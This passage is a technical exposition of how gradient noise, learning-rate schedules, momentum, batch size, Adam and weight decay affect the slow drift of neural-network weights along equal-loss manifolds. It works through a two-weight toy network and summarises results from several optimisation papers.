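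The total is so small because each step contributes an amount of order η² and the error lasts for only about 1/η steps. Their product is of order η, whereas a complete drift needs a total of several units. From the same start, the exact updates remove 0.01 per cent of Δ at η = 0.001 and 1.3 per cent at η = 0.1. At η = 0.5 they remove 57 per cent, most of it in the first two steps. So a fading error can remove a substantial part of Δ, but only at learning rates near the stability limit.

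Minibatch noise behaves in the same way if the network can fit all its data. Suppose the network sees one input z at a time and has to return it unchanged. The error on that example is z(xy − 1), and the identity becomes

new Δ = (1 − η²z⁴r²) Δ

Choosing examples at random now makes the shrinkage random, but r still goes to zero for every input at once. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, z⁴ averages 3, so sampling raises the total loss of imbalance at η = 0.01 from about 0.1 to about 0.3 per cent. All of this loss happens during the approach to the hyperbola, and sampling adds no drift afterwards.

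*Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows that minibatch noise vanishes at zero training loss for any architecture and any non-negative loss. This contradicts the common assumption that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, because the Hessian generally isn't zero there.

HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shape Matters* that minibatch SGD therefore stays at an exact fit if it starts there, however poor the solution. Xu and colleagues found that SGD's bias toward solutions with small gradient fluctuations disappears with full-batch gradient descent. This bias also disappears for minibatch SGD on a manifold of exact fits.

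The error can persist even with clean data and full batches. For η between 1 and about 1.24, Hofmann's noiseless network settles into a stable cycle of two points, one on each side of the hyperbola. At η = 1.1, the imbalance near this cycle falls by 20 per cent every two steps, which gives a drift time of about 9 steps. This oscillation has the same balancing effect as persistent noise.

### Too slow to finish, or stopped for good

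A run that stays near (2, 0.5) for a million steps may be drifting too slowly, or it may have stopped drifting because the error has died out. With lasting noise of σ = 0.1 and a learning rate of η = 0.001, a million steps remove 1 per cent of the imbalance and 100 million would remove 63 per cent, so more steps or a higher learning rate would help. If the error has died out, another 100 million steps would remove none of the imbalance.

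Raising the learning rate distinguishes lasting noise from fading noise. An increase from 0.001 to 0.1 makes drift from lasting noise about 10,000 times faster. With fading noise, the same increase has no effect once the error has reached zero. The run then moves again only if the learning rate exceeds 0.47, where the point (2, 0.5) becomes unstable.

Whether the noise lasts or fades depends on the variance of the gradients at the solution. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) distinguishes the interpolation regime, in which this variance is zero, from the low-noise regime, in which it is small. The loss can fall at nearly the same speed in both, but drift eventually finishes only in the low-noise regime. It can still be too slow for most people to notice: at η = 0.01, a remaining label noise of σ = 0.01 gives a drift time of about 100 million steps.

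The drift can also finish if the error fades slowly enough. If r² falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, its sum grows without limit, although only as the logarithm of t. If r² falls as 1/t², the sum is finite. So even when the training loss tends to zero, we need to know how fast it falls to tell whether the drift can finish.

### Summed loss in diagonal networks

Balancing the two-weight network never changes its output, but the same contraction affects the function that a diagonal linear network learns. This network, which Li, Wang and Arora studied with label noise, represents each coefficient of a linear function as a difference of two squares, a² − b². The two-weight network is the one-input case, with a = (x + y)/2 and b = (x − y)/2, so Δ = 4ab.

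For each input, an SGD step multiplies a by 1 − ηg and b by 1 + ηg, where g is the prediction error times the value of the input. The product ab therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − η²g², just as Δ did.

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied this model with more inputs than examples, so that many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. All the weights start at the same value α. Without noise, a small α leads to sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are near zero, and a large α leads to solutions that spread small coefficients over many inputs. They proved, for a continuous-time version of SGD, that minibatch noise leads to the solution that noiseless training would have found from a smaller starting value:

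effective α = α × exp(−2η² × m × loss summed over all steps)

Here m is the mean square of the relevant input. The noise vanishes when the model fits the data exactly, and the loss summed over training is finite, so the exponent is also finite. If the loss falls slowly, the sum is larger and the solution is sparser.

In one experiment, Pesme and colleagues used 40 examples with 100 inputs each, of which only 5 mattered. They ran SGD from α = 0.01 and computed the effective starting values from the losses during the run. Gradient descent without noise, started from those values, reached approximately the same solution. Two SGD runs from α = 0.1 that differed only in the random choice of examples had different summed losses, and the run with the larger sum predicted held-out data better. So when noise fades, the random choice of examples early in a run still affects the final solution.

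The size of the effect again depends on the learning rate. The theorem covers only rates below a limit whose denominator includes a factor of more than 800. At these rates, α shrinks by less than 0.1 per cent if the loss falls about as quickly as it would without noise. In their experiments, Pesme and colleagues used the largest learning rate at which training still converged. Over a range of starting values, SGD found better solutions than gradient descent, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The formula evidently holds at rates well above those the proof covers, but the proof doesn't establish a large benefit from minibatch noise.

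Pesme and colleagues also added fresh label noise, either +2δ or −2δ at random. The sum in the exponent then runs over the loss plus δ², so it keeps growing as long as the noise lasts. They warn that too much label noise slows the improvement on held-out data or prevents the weights from converging.

HaoChen and colleagues took this to an extreme in a similar model, proving that SGD with label noise recovers a sparse solution from arbitrarily large starting weights. The main phase takes about 1/η steps instead of 1/η² because the noise is enormous. The proof sets η to about 1/δ², where δ is now the full size of each label perturbation, so 1/(η²δ²) equals 1/η. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a model with 100 inputs and starting weights of 1 would need label perturbations of 10,000, thousands of times larger than typical labels in the model.

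Pesme and colleagues ask whether summed loss controls the outcome in ordinary deep networks, and the question is still open. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites related evidence that large learning rates in nonlinear networks can keep the loss from falling for a while, and that the noise favours sparser solutions during that period. A long plateau adds a lot to the summed loss, so this evidence fits the diagonal model, although it doesn't confirm the exponential formula.

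### What keeps noise alive in practice

Minibatch noise persists whenever the network can't bring every example's gradient to zero at the same point. Unpredictable targets are the clearest case. In linear regression with far more examples than weights, Ziyin and colleagues found that one part of the noise covariance depends on the current misfit and another is proportional to the variance of the label errors. The second part remains after training has settled, even though the wrong labels never change. The next word of a text is similarly uncertain, and a language model that sees each passage only once has no chance to memorize it. Weight decay also sustains some minibatch noise by keeping the weights away from an exact fit, and it shrinks Δ directly.

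Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training inputs, causes lasting noise only if the network can't fit all the altered versions. Suppose the two-weight network has to output 1 for an input that varies randomly around 1, like a picture whose brightness changes while its label stays the same. No value of xy fits every version, so the noise lasts. A larger network might learn to ignore brightness, and then the noise from this source would fade.

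Dropout usually leaves lasting noise as well and causes the fast drift, over about 1/(ησ²) steps, that Shalova and colleagues derived. The two-weight network doesn't have this fast drift. If each weight is multiplied at every step by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation σ = 0.1, the loss averaged over these factors depends only on the product xy, so it has no slope along the hyperbola. The imbalance still shrinks through the squared noise, with a drift time of about 1/(2η²σ²). At η = 0.01 that is 500,000 steps, compared with 10,000 from the general estimate. Shalova and colleagues note that the quantity this kind of noise reduces doesn't change when the weights are rescaled, and the points on each branch of the hyperbola differ only by rescaling.

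Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. It reaches zero only when that probability is 1, which requires infinitely large weights. For a single example with two possible labels, the two-weight network has the loss ln(1 + e^(−xy)), and the identity for Δ still holds if r is the probability of the wrong label. This probability is never zero, but it falls slightly faster than 1/t, so the sum of its squares is finite. If training starts at xy = 0 and Δ = 3.75 with η = 0.01 and never stops, the imbalance shrinks by about 0.16 per cent in total.

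The weights do become more equal in relative terms, because xy keeps growing while Δ stays nearly constant. This is slow too, and noise does not contribute to it. After about 120,000 steps, xy reaches 10 and x is still 20 per cent larger than y. Pesme and colleagues left open how their result carries over to losses of this type.

Label smoothing replaces the certain label with a softer target, such as a probability of 0.9 for the correct label and 0.1 for the other. HaoChen and colleagues mention it together with label noise, but the two can have opposite effects on drift. With the smoothed target, the two-weight network fits the example exactly at xy = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, where the gradient is zero and the drift stops. If we instead flip the label at random in 10 per cent of the steps, the average gradient and the best value of xy are the same, but the error in a single step is either −0.1 or 0.9,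 and its square averages 0.09. The drift therefore continues, with a drift time of about 110,000 steps at η = 0.01.

Deliberate label noise has had some practical use. Damian and colleagues mention it as an extra regularizer for large-batch training, where minibatch noise is weak. HaoChen and colleagues trained VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Adding Gaussian noise to large-batch updates improved the validation error by around 2 per cent, and adding label noise improved it by around 15 per cent. Small-batch training did just as well as label noise, even though its own noise vanishes once the network fits the data exactly. The benefit of small batches must therefore have come from the period before the network fitted its data, or from examples that it never fitted completely.

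## Learning-rate schedules and early stopping

The drift times calculated so far assume a constant learning rate, but most training runs lower the rate as they go. Because drift per step is proportional to η², a step at a tenth of the peak rate moves the weights only a hundredth as far along the manifold. To calculate how far a run has drifted, we need its whole schedule as well as its number of steps.

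### Adding up the squared rates

In the two-weight network, each step multiplies the imbalance Δ by 1 − η²ρ². Hofmann's derivation of this factor holds for each step separately, so η can change from one step to the next. Taking logarithms and adding up the steps gives, for small η and lasting label noise,

ln(final Δ) ≈ ln(starting Δ) − sum of η²σ²/B over all steps

The sum on the right is the number of drift times that the run has completed. If the noise and the batch size stay constant, it equals σ²/B times the sum of η² over all steps.

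The same rule holds for the straight valley, where the position u changes by −η²ch′/4 per step, or by −ch′/4 per unit of accumulated squared learning rate. The second rate doesn't depend on η, so two runs with different schedules follow the same path and are at the same point whenever their sums of η² are equal.

Wang, Malladi and colleagues (2023) proved a general version for the slow SDE in *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD*. If λ is the current learning rate divided by a reference rate, the drift is proportional to λ² and the random wandering to λ. The variance of the wandering is then also proportional to λ², so a schedule speeds up or slows down both movements by the same factor. The theorem allows sudden cuts in the rate, provided the changes over a run add up to no more than a fixed multiple of the reference rate.

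Close to the stability limit, the plain sum of η² underestimates the contribution of the highest rates. In the two-weight network, the exact weight of a step is η²/(1 − η), not η². A linear decay from 0.5 to zero therefore produces 27 per cent of the drift of a constant rate of 0.5, whereas the plain sum gives 33 per cent.

Under some schedules, the drift never finishes, however long training runs. A standard set of conditions that guarantees SGD converges requires the sum of η to be infinite and the sum of η² to be finite. The second condition also limits the total drift. A rate that falls as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps, narrowly fails it, because the sum of its squares grows as the logarithm of t. Even so, with η = 0.1/√t and σ = 0.1, the two-weight network would need about e^10,000 steps to complete a single drift time.

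### Common schedules compared

We can compare schedules by dividing each one's accumulated squared learning rate by that of a run held at the peak rate for the same number of steps. Let s be the fraction of the run completed, from 0 to 1.

A linear decay to zero has the relative rate 1 − s. The average of (1 − s)² over the run is 1/3.

A cosine schedule has the relative rate (1 + cos πs)/2, which falls slowly at the start and end of the run and quickly in the middle. Its square is (1 + 2 cos πs + cos² πs)/4. Over the whole run, cos πs averages zero and cos² πs averages ½, so the squared rate averages (1 + ½)/4 = 3/8. The first half of the run contributes 0.347 of this 0.375, or 92 per cent.

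Three stages of equal length, with the learning rate cut tenfold between stages, give (1 + 0.01 + 0.0001)/3, or about 0.34. The first stage contributes 99 per cent of this total.

A constant rate with a linear decay over the last 20 per cent of the run gives 0.8 + 0.2/3, or about 0.87. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) used a schedule of this type for 120 epochs, after two warm-up epochs. If the warm-up and the decay are both linear, the warm-up lowers the figure only to 0.86.

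The last column of the table applies these figures to the two-weight network with σ = 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.01. At that rate, the network's drift time is about a million steps.

| Schedule | Accumulated η², relative to a constant rate | Share from the first half | Share from the last quarter | Imbalance left after 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
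| Constant, then linear decay over the last 20% | 0.87 | 58% | 13% | 7% |
| Cosine | 0.375 | 92% | 0.3% | 32% |
| Three stages, each ten times lower | 0.34 | 99.5% | less than 0.01% | 36% |
| Linear decay | 0.33 | 87.5% | 1.6% | 37% |

The linear and cosine schedules have the same average learning rate, half the peak, but the cosine run drifts an eighth further because its rate stays near the peak for longer. All the figures assume the same peak rate. A schedule that allows a higher peak can easily make up the difference. For example, raising the peak of a linear decay by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, gives the same total drift as the constant rate.

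### What a late decay changes

The training loss often drops sharply after a cut in the learning rate η. Much of this drop can come from reduced jitter across the valley rather than from finding a better solution, because the jitter's variance, and therefore its contribution to the loss, is proportional to η. Wang and colleagues derive the same plateau from a general estimate of how much one step changes the loss. They find that noise stops further progress when the loss is of order η times the noise variance.

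Take the valley with h = 1 + u² again, at u = 1, with c = 1 and a cut from η = 0.01 to 0.001. Before the cut, the average loss is 0.005. Within about a thousand steps it falls to nearly 0.0005. As the weights come down the valley walls, they also slide a little towards the wider part, by

c h′ × (old η − new η) / (8h)

which is about 0.001 here. The flattest point is a distance of 1 away, so the run has cut its loss by 90 per cent while covering 0.1 per cent of that distance. After that, the drift continues at a hundredth of its former speed. It takes 100,000 steps at the new rate to move as far as 1,000 steps did before.

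The timing of the decay matters most for a run that reaches a low loss only after the first cut in the learning rate. Suppose the schedule has three stages of 100,000 steps each, at rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the drift time at 0.1 is 10,000 steps. The stages then last 10, 0.1 and 0.001 drift times, each measured at that stage's own rate.

If the run was already jittering around the manifold during the first stage, the jitter kept its loss high, and it had ten drift times to approach the favoured solution. The low loss after the cut only makes this solution visible. If the run reached the manifold only after the cut, it has about 0.1 drift times left, and 90 per cent of its original distance from the favoured solution will remain at the end, even though two thirds of the steps come after the cut.

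The loss curve alone may not distinguish these two histories. To tell them apart, one could copy the weights just before the cut and continue from the copy with noiseless gradient descent. If the weights were jittering around the manifold, the loss will fall to its minimum within a few multiples of 1/η steps, and the weights will hardly move. *Flatter, Faster* (Cowsik, Can and Glorioso, 2022) uses a similar step at the end of an image-classification experiment. It projects the weights back onto the manifold before measuring test accuracy, so that differences in jitter do not distort the comparison between runs.

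When minibatch noise fades as the network fits its data, a late learning-rate decay slows the drift even more. In the diagonal network of Pesme and colleagues, the effect of each step is proportional to the square of the learning rate times the current loss. A decay that lowers both the learning rate and the loss by a factor of ten therefore reduces the effect of each step by a factor of 1,000.

### A proof that needs three learning rates

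HaoChen and colleagues prove that training from large starting weights recovers a sparse solution, but their theorem depends on a schedule in which the learning rate falls twice. In their model, each input's coefficient is the square of a weight. As before, δ is the size of each label perturbation, but e is now the permitted error in the final weights. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

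| Phase | Learning rate | Steps | Sum of η | Sum of η²δ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/δ | 1 | 1/δ | 1 |
| 2 | 1/δ² | δ² | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | e²/δ² | δ²/e² | 1 | e² |

The sum of η measures how far the average gradient can move the weights, and the sum of η²δ² measures the effect of the noise. In phase 1, the noise causes almost all of the change in the weights. It multiplies each weight by random factors that average to about 1, but a typical weight still shrinks. For example, a 50 per cent rise followed by a 50 per cent fall leaves 75 per cent of the original value. By the end of the phase, all the weights are at most 1/d, where d is the number of inputs.

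Phase 1 requires a high learning rate because the noise shrinks the weights by an amount of order η²δ² per step, while the gradient can enlarge them by an amount of order η. At a low rate, the gradient's effect would exceed the noise's, and the model would fit the data close to its poor starting point. Phase 1 must also end before the noise makes the useful weights too small to grow back.

In phase 2 the gradient and the noise have effects of similar size. The gradient is stronger for weights on the inputs that matter and brings them to within 0.1 of their correct values, while the noise is stronger for the other weights and keeps shrinking them towards zero.

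Phase 3 begins after training has selected the right inputs, and it reduces the remaining error on the useful weights to e. The variance of the jitter is proportional to ηδ², so jitter of size e requires η to be about e²/δ². This is why the learning rate in this phase contains the factor e². For e = 0.1, phase 3 takes 100 times as many steps as phase 2 but adds only 1 per cent as much to the accumulated effect of the noise.

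The theorem proves that this schedule works, but it doesn't prove that training needs exactly three stages. It also gives a reason to lower the rate late in training, because a high rate selects the solution and a low rate then makes the weights accurate.

### Larger batches

A larger batch reduces the gradient noise, but it also means fewer steps per epoch. For E epochs over n examples, the number of steps is En/B, and the number of drift times completed in the two-weight network at a constant rate becomes

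(En/B) × η²σ²/B = Enσ² × (η/B)²

At a fixed number of epochs, the drift thus depends on the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size. The linear scaling rule, which raises η in proportion to B, leaves it unchanged. Square-root scaling, which raises η in proportion to √B, makes it shrink as 1/B. If the number of steps is fixed instead, square-root scaling preserves the drift and linear scaling increases it. For a batch eight times as large, the drift changes by these factors:

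| Change in η | Same number of epochs | Same number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/64 | 1/8 |
| √8, or about 2.8 times higher | 1/8 | 1 |
| 8 times higher | 1 | 8 |

Linear scaling also preserves the variance of the jitter and the distance that the average gradient can move the weights in one epoch, because both are proportional to η/B. It works only while the higher learning rate remains stable. In the two-weight network, the point (1, 1) becomes unstable at η = 1, so in a run that starts at η = 0.1, the batch size and learning rate can each increase by less than a factor of ten.

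Some practitioners increase the batch size B during training instead of lowering the learning rate η. A tenfold increase in B reduces the variance of the jitter to a tenth and the drift per epoch to a hundredth, just as a tenfold cut in η does. The larger batch also reduces the number of steps per epoch to a tenth.

These calculations assume that the noise variance falls as 1/B. Fresh label noise scales this way up to the full batch, provided each example gets its own perturbation, but minibatch noise is zero at full batch.

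### Momentum and the effective learning rate

Most SGD runs also use momentum, which keeps a decaying total m of past gradients:

new m = βm + gradient

new weights = old weights − η × new m

With momentum β, each gradient moves the weights by η times its size at the current step, ηβ times at the next, ηβ² times at the one after that, and so on. These contributions add up to an effective learning rate of η/(1 − β). With the common setting β = 0.9, this is ten times η, so at a fixed η momentum makes the drift 100 times faster. With β = 0.99, the drift is 10,000 times faster.

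Cowsik and colleagues asked how far one can push this acceleration. As β approaches 1, the drift along the valley speeds up, but the momentum takes about 1/(1 − β) steps to forget old gradients, and the jitter takes about as long to settle. Training near the valley can't finish faster than the slower of the two processes. With η = 0.001 and all unknown constants set to 1, the times are:

| β | Effective rate | Steps to forget old gradients | Steps to drift |
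|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

The two times are equal at β = 0.99. In general, they are equal when 1 − β is proportional to η^(2/3), the setting Cowsik and colleagues recommend.

They tested this prediction on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, with CIFAR-10. They first trained the network to perfect training accuracy using full batches and no label noise, then continued with label noise for a fixed number of epochs, using many combinations of η and β. The value of 1 − β that gave the best test accuracy scaled as η to the power 0.66, almost exactly as predicted. The fitted formula gives a best β of about 0.995 for η = 0.01, well above the usual 0.9.

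Most, and perhaps all, of this acceleration comes from the higher effective learning rate. At β = 0.99 the effective rate in the table is 0.1, and plain SGD with a rate of 0.1 would also drift in about 100 steps. For label noise, Cowsik and colleagues' drift formula is the plain SGD formula with η replaced by η/(1 − β). Their ResNet experiment varied β at each fixed η, which also changed the effective rate, so it can't show whether momentum has any further benefit.

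Wang and colleagues compared SGD with and without momentum at the same effective rate, now written η. They proved that, as η goes to zero, both follow the same slow SDE over about 1/η² steps. Momentum makes each update less noisy by averaging past gradients. With β = 0.9 and purely random gradients, the variance of a single update is 19 times smaller than in plain SGD. But successive updates then point in similar directions, so their errors add up. After many steps the total variance is the same as for plain SGD, apart from a constant lag worth about ten steps.

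The theorem requires the influence of old gradients on the momentum to fade in fewer than about 1/η steps. The setting Cowsik and colleagues recommend falls outside this range. In the table, the memory at β = 0.99 lasts 100 steps, while 1 divided by the effective rate is 10. The matching drift formula suggests that the equivalence extends beyond this range for label noise.

Even at the same effective rate, SGD with momentum and plain SGD differ in stability. In a valley of curvature h, plain SGD is stable up to a rate of 2/h. Momentum raises this limit to 2(1 + β)/((1 − β)h), which is 19 times higher for β = 0.9. A run with momentum can therefore use effective rates at which plain SGD would diverge, and so can drift faster.

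The experiments by Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. When they trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet, plain SGD with a matched learning rate did about as well as momentum at a batch size of 1,024, but clearly worse at larger batches, where the best learning rates are higher. When they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on five tasks, average accuracy differed by at most 0.7 percentage points between the two methods.

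In a third experiment, on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 512, momentum had a clear advantage at the original learning rate. Wang and colleagues then divided the learning rate by a factor ℓ, multiplied the noise variance by ℓ and trained for ℓ times as many steps. This leaves the sum of η² times the noise variance unchanged, since (1/ℓ²) × ℓ × ℓ = 1, but reduces the instability from large steps. Momentum's advantage disappeared as ℓ increased. All three experiments measured accuracy rather than movement along a manifold, so they support the theorem only indirectly.

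### Stopping before the slow effects appear

How much drift early stopping prevents depends on the learning-rate schedule. A cosine run that stops halfway has completed 92 per cent of its planned drift, compared with 50 per cent for a run at a constant rate. A 100-epoch cosine run stopped after 50 epochs has accumulated 1.85 times as much drift as a cosine run planned for 50 epochs, although its jitter is still large when it stops.

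Suppose an early-stopping rule ends a run after ten epochs without improvement on held-out examples. With a drift time of a million steps and 1,560 steps per epoch, those ten epochs reduce the distance to the favoured solution by 1.6 per cent. Random fluctuations in the held-out error can hide such a small change, so the rule may end the run long before the drift is complete.

Hanselle and colleagues found that short runs can be badly misleading about which training method will do best. In a pilot study on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the labels wrong, they compared plain training with two regularizers at several strengths, label smoothing and Mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures and their labels. The ranking of the configurations after 20 epochs had a correlation of −0.8 with the ranking after 180 epochs, where −1 would be a complete reversal. In a 120-epoch run, a search that repeatedly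 drops the worst-performing configurations would have discarded the one that eventually did best if it made its cut before epoch 60.

Very long runs were also misleading, because they exaggerated the advantage of mixup over plain training. Mixup was ahead by 1.8 percentage points after 60 epochs, 5.9 after 120 and 7.2 after 180. When Hanselle and colleagues chose the length of each run by its validation results, the advantage was only 1.9 points. Most of the apparent gain came from plain training getting worse after its best point. The wrong labels in this study stayed the same throughout training, so the widening gap is evidence about memorization and doesn't show that any of the networks drifted along a manifold.

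Fresh label noise can also need more time to work than it takes to fit the data. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) analyses a small network whose inputs each contain a weak signal, which determines the label, and strong random noise. Plain gradient descent fits the training labels by memorizing the noise in the inputs, and its test error stays at 0.24 or more. Flipping a small random share of the labels at every step prevents the network from fully memorizing that noise, and it eventually learns the signal. Its test error becomes very small, while its training loss stays high.

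Plain descent needs about n × SNR² times as many steps to fit the data as label-noise descent needs to generalize, where n is the number of examples and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. The theorem assumes n × SNR² is much smaller than 1. If it is 0.01, label-noise descent needs about 100 times as many steps as plain descent. The comparison ignores constant factors and ties the width of the network to the training loss at which plain descent counts as finished.

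Training loss is a poor stopping signal in this model because it never becomes small in the run that generalizes. Both step counts in the analysis by Huang and colleagues are proportional to 1/η, so halving the learning rate doubles them, whereas it would quadruple the 1/η² delay of noise-driven drift. The theorem gives a time at which the test error is small, but the error might already be small somewhat earlier.

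The usual argument for early stopping is that networks first learn general patterns and later memorize wrong labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, tested this argument on 5,600 correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs and 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels that stayed fixed for all 1,500 epochs. Small or shallow networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorized the cars. Larger, deeper networks reached their best test results after they had memorized every car's label, and stopping early brought no visible benefit. Runs with data augmentation, a cosine decay of the learning rate and a long final stage at a constant rate gave the same qualitative result.

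Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also solved a simpler model, a kernel method, which predicts labels from fixed measures of similarity between inputs. The test error is lowest either at some finite time or only once the model fits the training data perfectly, depending on the balance between the part of the kernel that learns the shared rule and the part that fits random labels. They leave open how deep networks arrive at a favourable balance.

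This is a different kind of noise from the one that drives lasting drift. The kernel model follows the exact gradient in continuous time, so it has no gradient noise, and further training improves it only because it has not finished fitting the data. In the deep networks, some minibatch noise can persist after every car is on the correct side of the decision boundary, because the squared error is not yet zero, but the experiments did not measure whether this noise moved the weights along a manifold. The results show that long training need not harm a large network that memorizes wrong labels, but they don't show how much drift the extra epochs produce.

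## How Adam and weight decay change the speed

The step counts so far are for SGD on the training loss alone. Most large models are trained with the Adam optimizer and with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Adam changes both the speed of the noise-driven drift and the solution it leads towards. Weight decay causes a separate drift along the equal-loss manifold, which is usually much faster.

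### Adam's update and its slow SDE

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

new m = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

new v = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

new weight = old weight − η × new m / (√(new v) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With the default settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m averages over about 10 steps and v over about 1,000. Dividing by √v makes a weight with small gradients move about as far per step as one with large gradients.

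Li, Wen and Lyu derived a slow SDE for Adam and several related optimizers. The drift again takes about 1/η² steps, and β₁ has no effect on it. Unlike the equation for SGD, this one also has to follow v, which changes according to

dv = K × (variance of the gradient noise − v) dt, with K = (1 − β₂)/η²

Under label noise, the variance of each gradient component is a constant α times the matching diagonal entry h of the Hessian, so v settles at αh. Adam then divides by √(αh), and the drift counts a change in each h with a weight proportional to 1/√h. The slope of √h is the slope of h divided by 2√h, so these weighted changes add up to the slope of

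√h₁ + √h₂ + √h₃ + …

Adam lowers this sum, which is the trace of the square root of the Hessian's diagonal, whereas SGD lowers the plain trace, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …. Li, Wen and Lyu proved that Adam's drift can stop only where the sum of square roots has no slope along the manifold. The proof does not show that every run reaches such a point.

In the two-weight network, the Hessian's diagonal on the hyperbola is (y², x²), so Adam's sum is |x| + |y| and (1, 1) is still a favoured solution. The speed is different, though. Once v has settled, Adam divides the gradient for x by σ times the average y, and the gradient for y by σ times the average x. To first order, every step then moves both weights by the same amount. Only the jitter changes x − y, which shrinks by a fraction of about η²/2 per step. The drift time is therefore

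2/η² steps

whatever the strength of the label noise, as long as the gradients are much larger than ε. At η = 0.01 this is 20,000 steps, compared with a million for SGD with σ = 0.1. Adam is faster here because dividing by σ raises the effective learning rate to about 0.1, and at that rate SGD would need only 9,000 steps. Typical learning rates for Adam are much lower. At η = 0.0003 the formula gives 22 million steps.

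### Sparse regression and a counterexample

Li, Wen and Lyu tested the prediction on the diagonal linear network. There, Adam favours coefficients whose square roots have a small sum, while SGD favours coefficients whose absolute values have a small sum. The absolute values of (1, 0) and (½, ½) have the same sum, but their square roots add up to 1 and 1.41 respectively. Adam therefore favours solutions that use few inputs more strongly than SGD does.

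Their test had 10,000 inputs, of which 50 mattered, and fresh label noise. They increased the number of training examples and ran each optimizer until the losses settled. Adam's test loss dropped suddenly to near zero at about 420 examples, while SGD's fell more gradually. Both optimizers reached a low test loss with fewer than 1,000 examples. Variants that divide by a different power of v showed the same sudden drop, even when that power was small, so the division by v is the likely cause.

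Adam did worse than SGD at recovering a low-rank matrix from linear measurements with noisy labels. Li, Wen and Lyu trained 2-layer and 5-layer linear networks, using β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and η = 0.001 for Adam. At both depths, Adam reached a lower sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries than SGD, but a higher Hessian trace. Its test error was also higher, although the training errors were similar. For this task, earlier theory had linked a low trace to a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favours low rank. The sum of square roots has no such link to rank, because it depends on the individual diagonal entries, which change when the coordinates are rotated.

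### Adam with a short memory

The theorem holds K constant while η goes to zero, so 1 − β₂ has to shrink in proportion to η². At η = 0.0003, K = 1 would require β₂ = 0.99999991, which gives v a memory of 11 million steps. Large language model training often uses β₂ = 0.95, which gives a memory of 20 steps and, at the same η, a K of about 560,000.

A single run always has some value of K, so this setting doesn't contradict the theorem outright. But the error bound contains an unknown constant that may grow with K. The matrix experiment agreed with the prediction even with K = 1,000, so the theory can hold when K is much larger than 1. Li, Wen and Lyu explain that v changes too quickly for their method when β₂ is far from 1, and they leave other scalings to future work.

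The two-weight network shows that the memory of v can matter a great deal. With β₁ = β₂ = 0 and ε = 0, Adam moves every weight by exactly η against the sign of its gradient. If x and y are both positive, their gradients always have the same sign, so x − y never changes and the drift disappears. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the two steps no longer cancel exactly in x − y, so this extreme case doesn't give the speed in practice, but it proves that any formula for the drift time must include β₂.

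Later work has treated fixed values of β₁ and β₂, but over a shorter period. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, replaced Adam with an equivalent method that has no memory and calculated the correction this requires. Without noise, the correction changes an approximate measure of sharpness, the sum of the absolute gradient components, with a coefficient of

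β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)

For β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95 this is 9 − 19 = −10, which is negative and so pushes training towards sharper regions. Minibatch noise adds terms that can counteract this push. The formula predicts that, at β₁ = 0.9, raising β₂ favours flatter regions when batches are small and sharper regions when they are large. The effect reverses at a batch size of about twice the noise scale, which is the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the full gradient.

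Cattaneo and Shigida found this reversal in a small transformer trained on Wikipedia text until it overfitted, and in a 280-million-parameter language model trained on about 25 billion tokens (pieces of words) without repeating any data.

Their approximation is accurate for about 1/η steps, which is about 3,300 steps at η = 0.0003, whereas 1/η² is 11 million. Some of its noise terms have components of the full gradient in the denominator, and these are zero on an equal-loss manifold. So neither theory gives the long-term drift at β₂ = 0.95.

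### Weight decay is faster by one power of η

Weight decay of strength γ multiplies every weight by 1 − ηγ at each step. With SGD and fresh label noise, the updates of the two-weight network become

new x = (1 − ηγ)x − ηρy

new y = (1 − ηγ)y − ηρx

where ρ is the noisy error. Each step multiplies x + y by 1 − ηγ − ηρ and x − y by 1 − ηγ + ηρ. The imbalance Δ = x² − y² is their product, so

new Δ = ((1 − ηγ)² − η²ρ²) Δ

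Setting γ = 0 gives back Hofmann's identity. For small η, decay lowers the logarithm of Δ by 2ηγ per step and noise lowers it by η²σ². With γ = 0.0005 and σ = 0.1, the drift times from each cause alone are:

| Learning rate η | Weight decay, 1/(2ηγ) | Label noise, about 1/(η²σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 steps | 9,000 steps |
| 0.01 | 100,000 steps | 1 million steps |
| 0.001 | 1 million steps | 100 million steps |
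| 0.0001 | 10 million steps | 10 billion steps |

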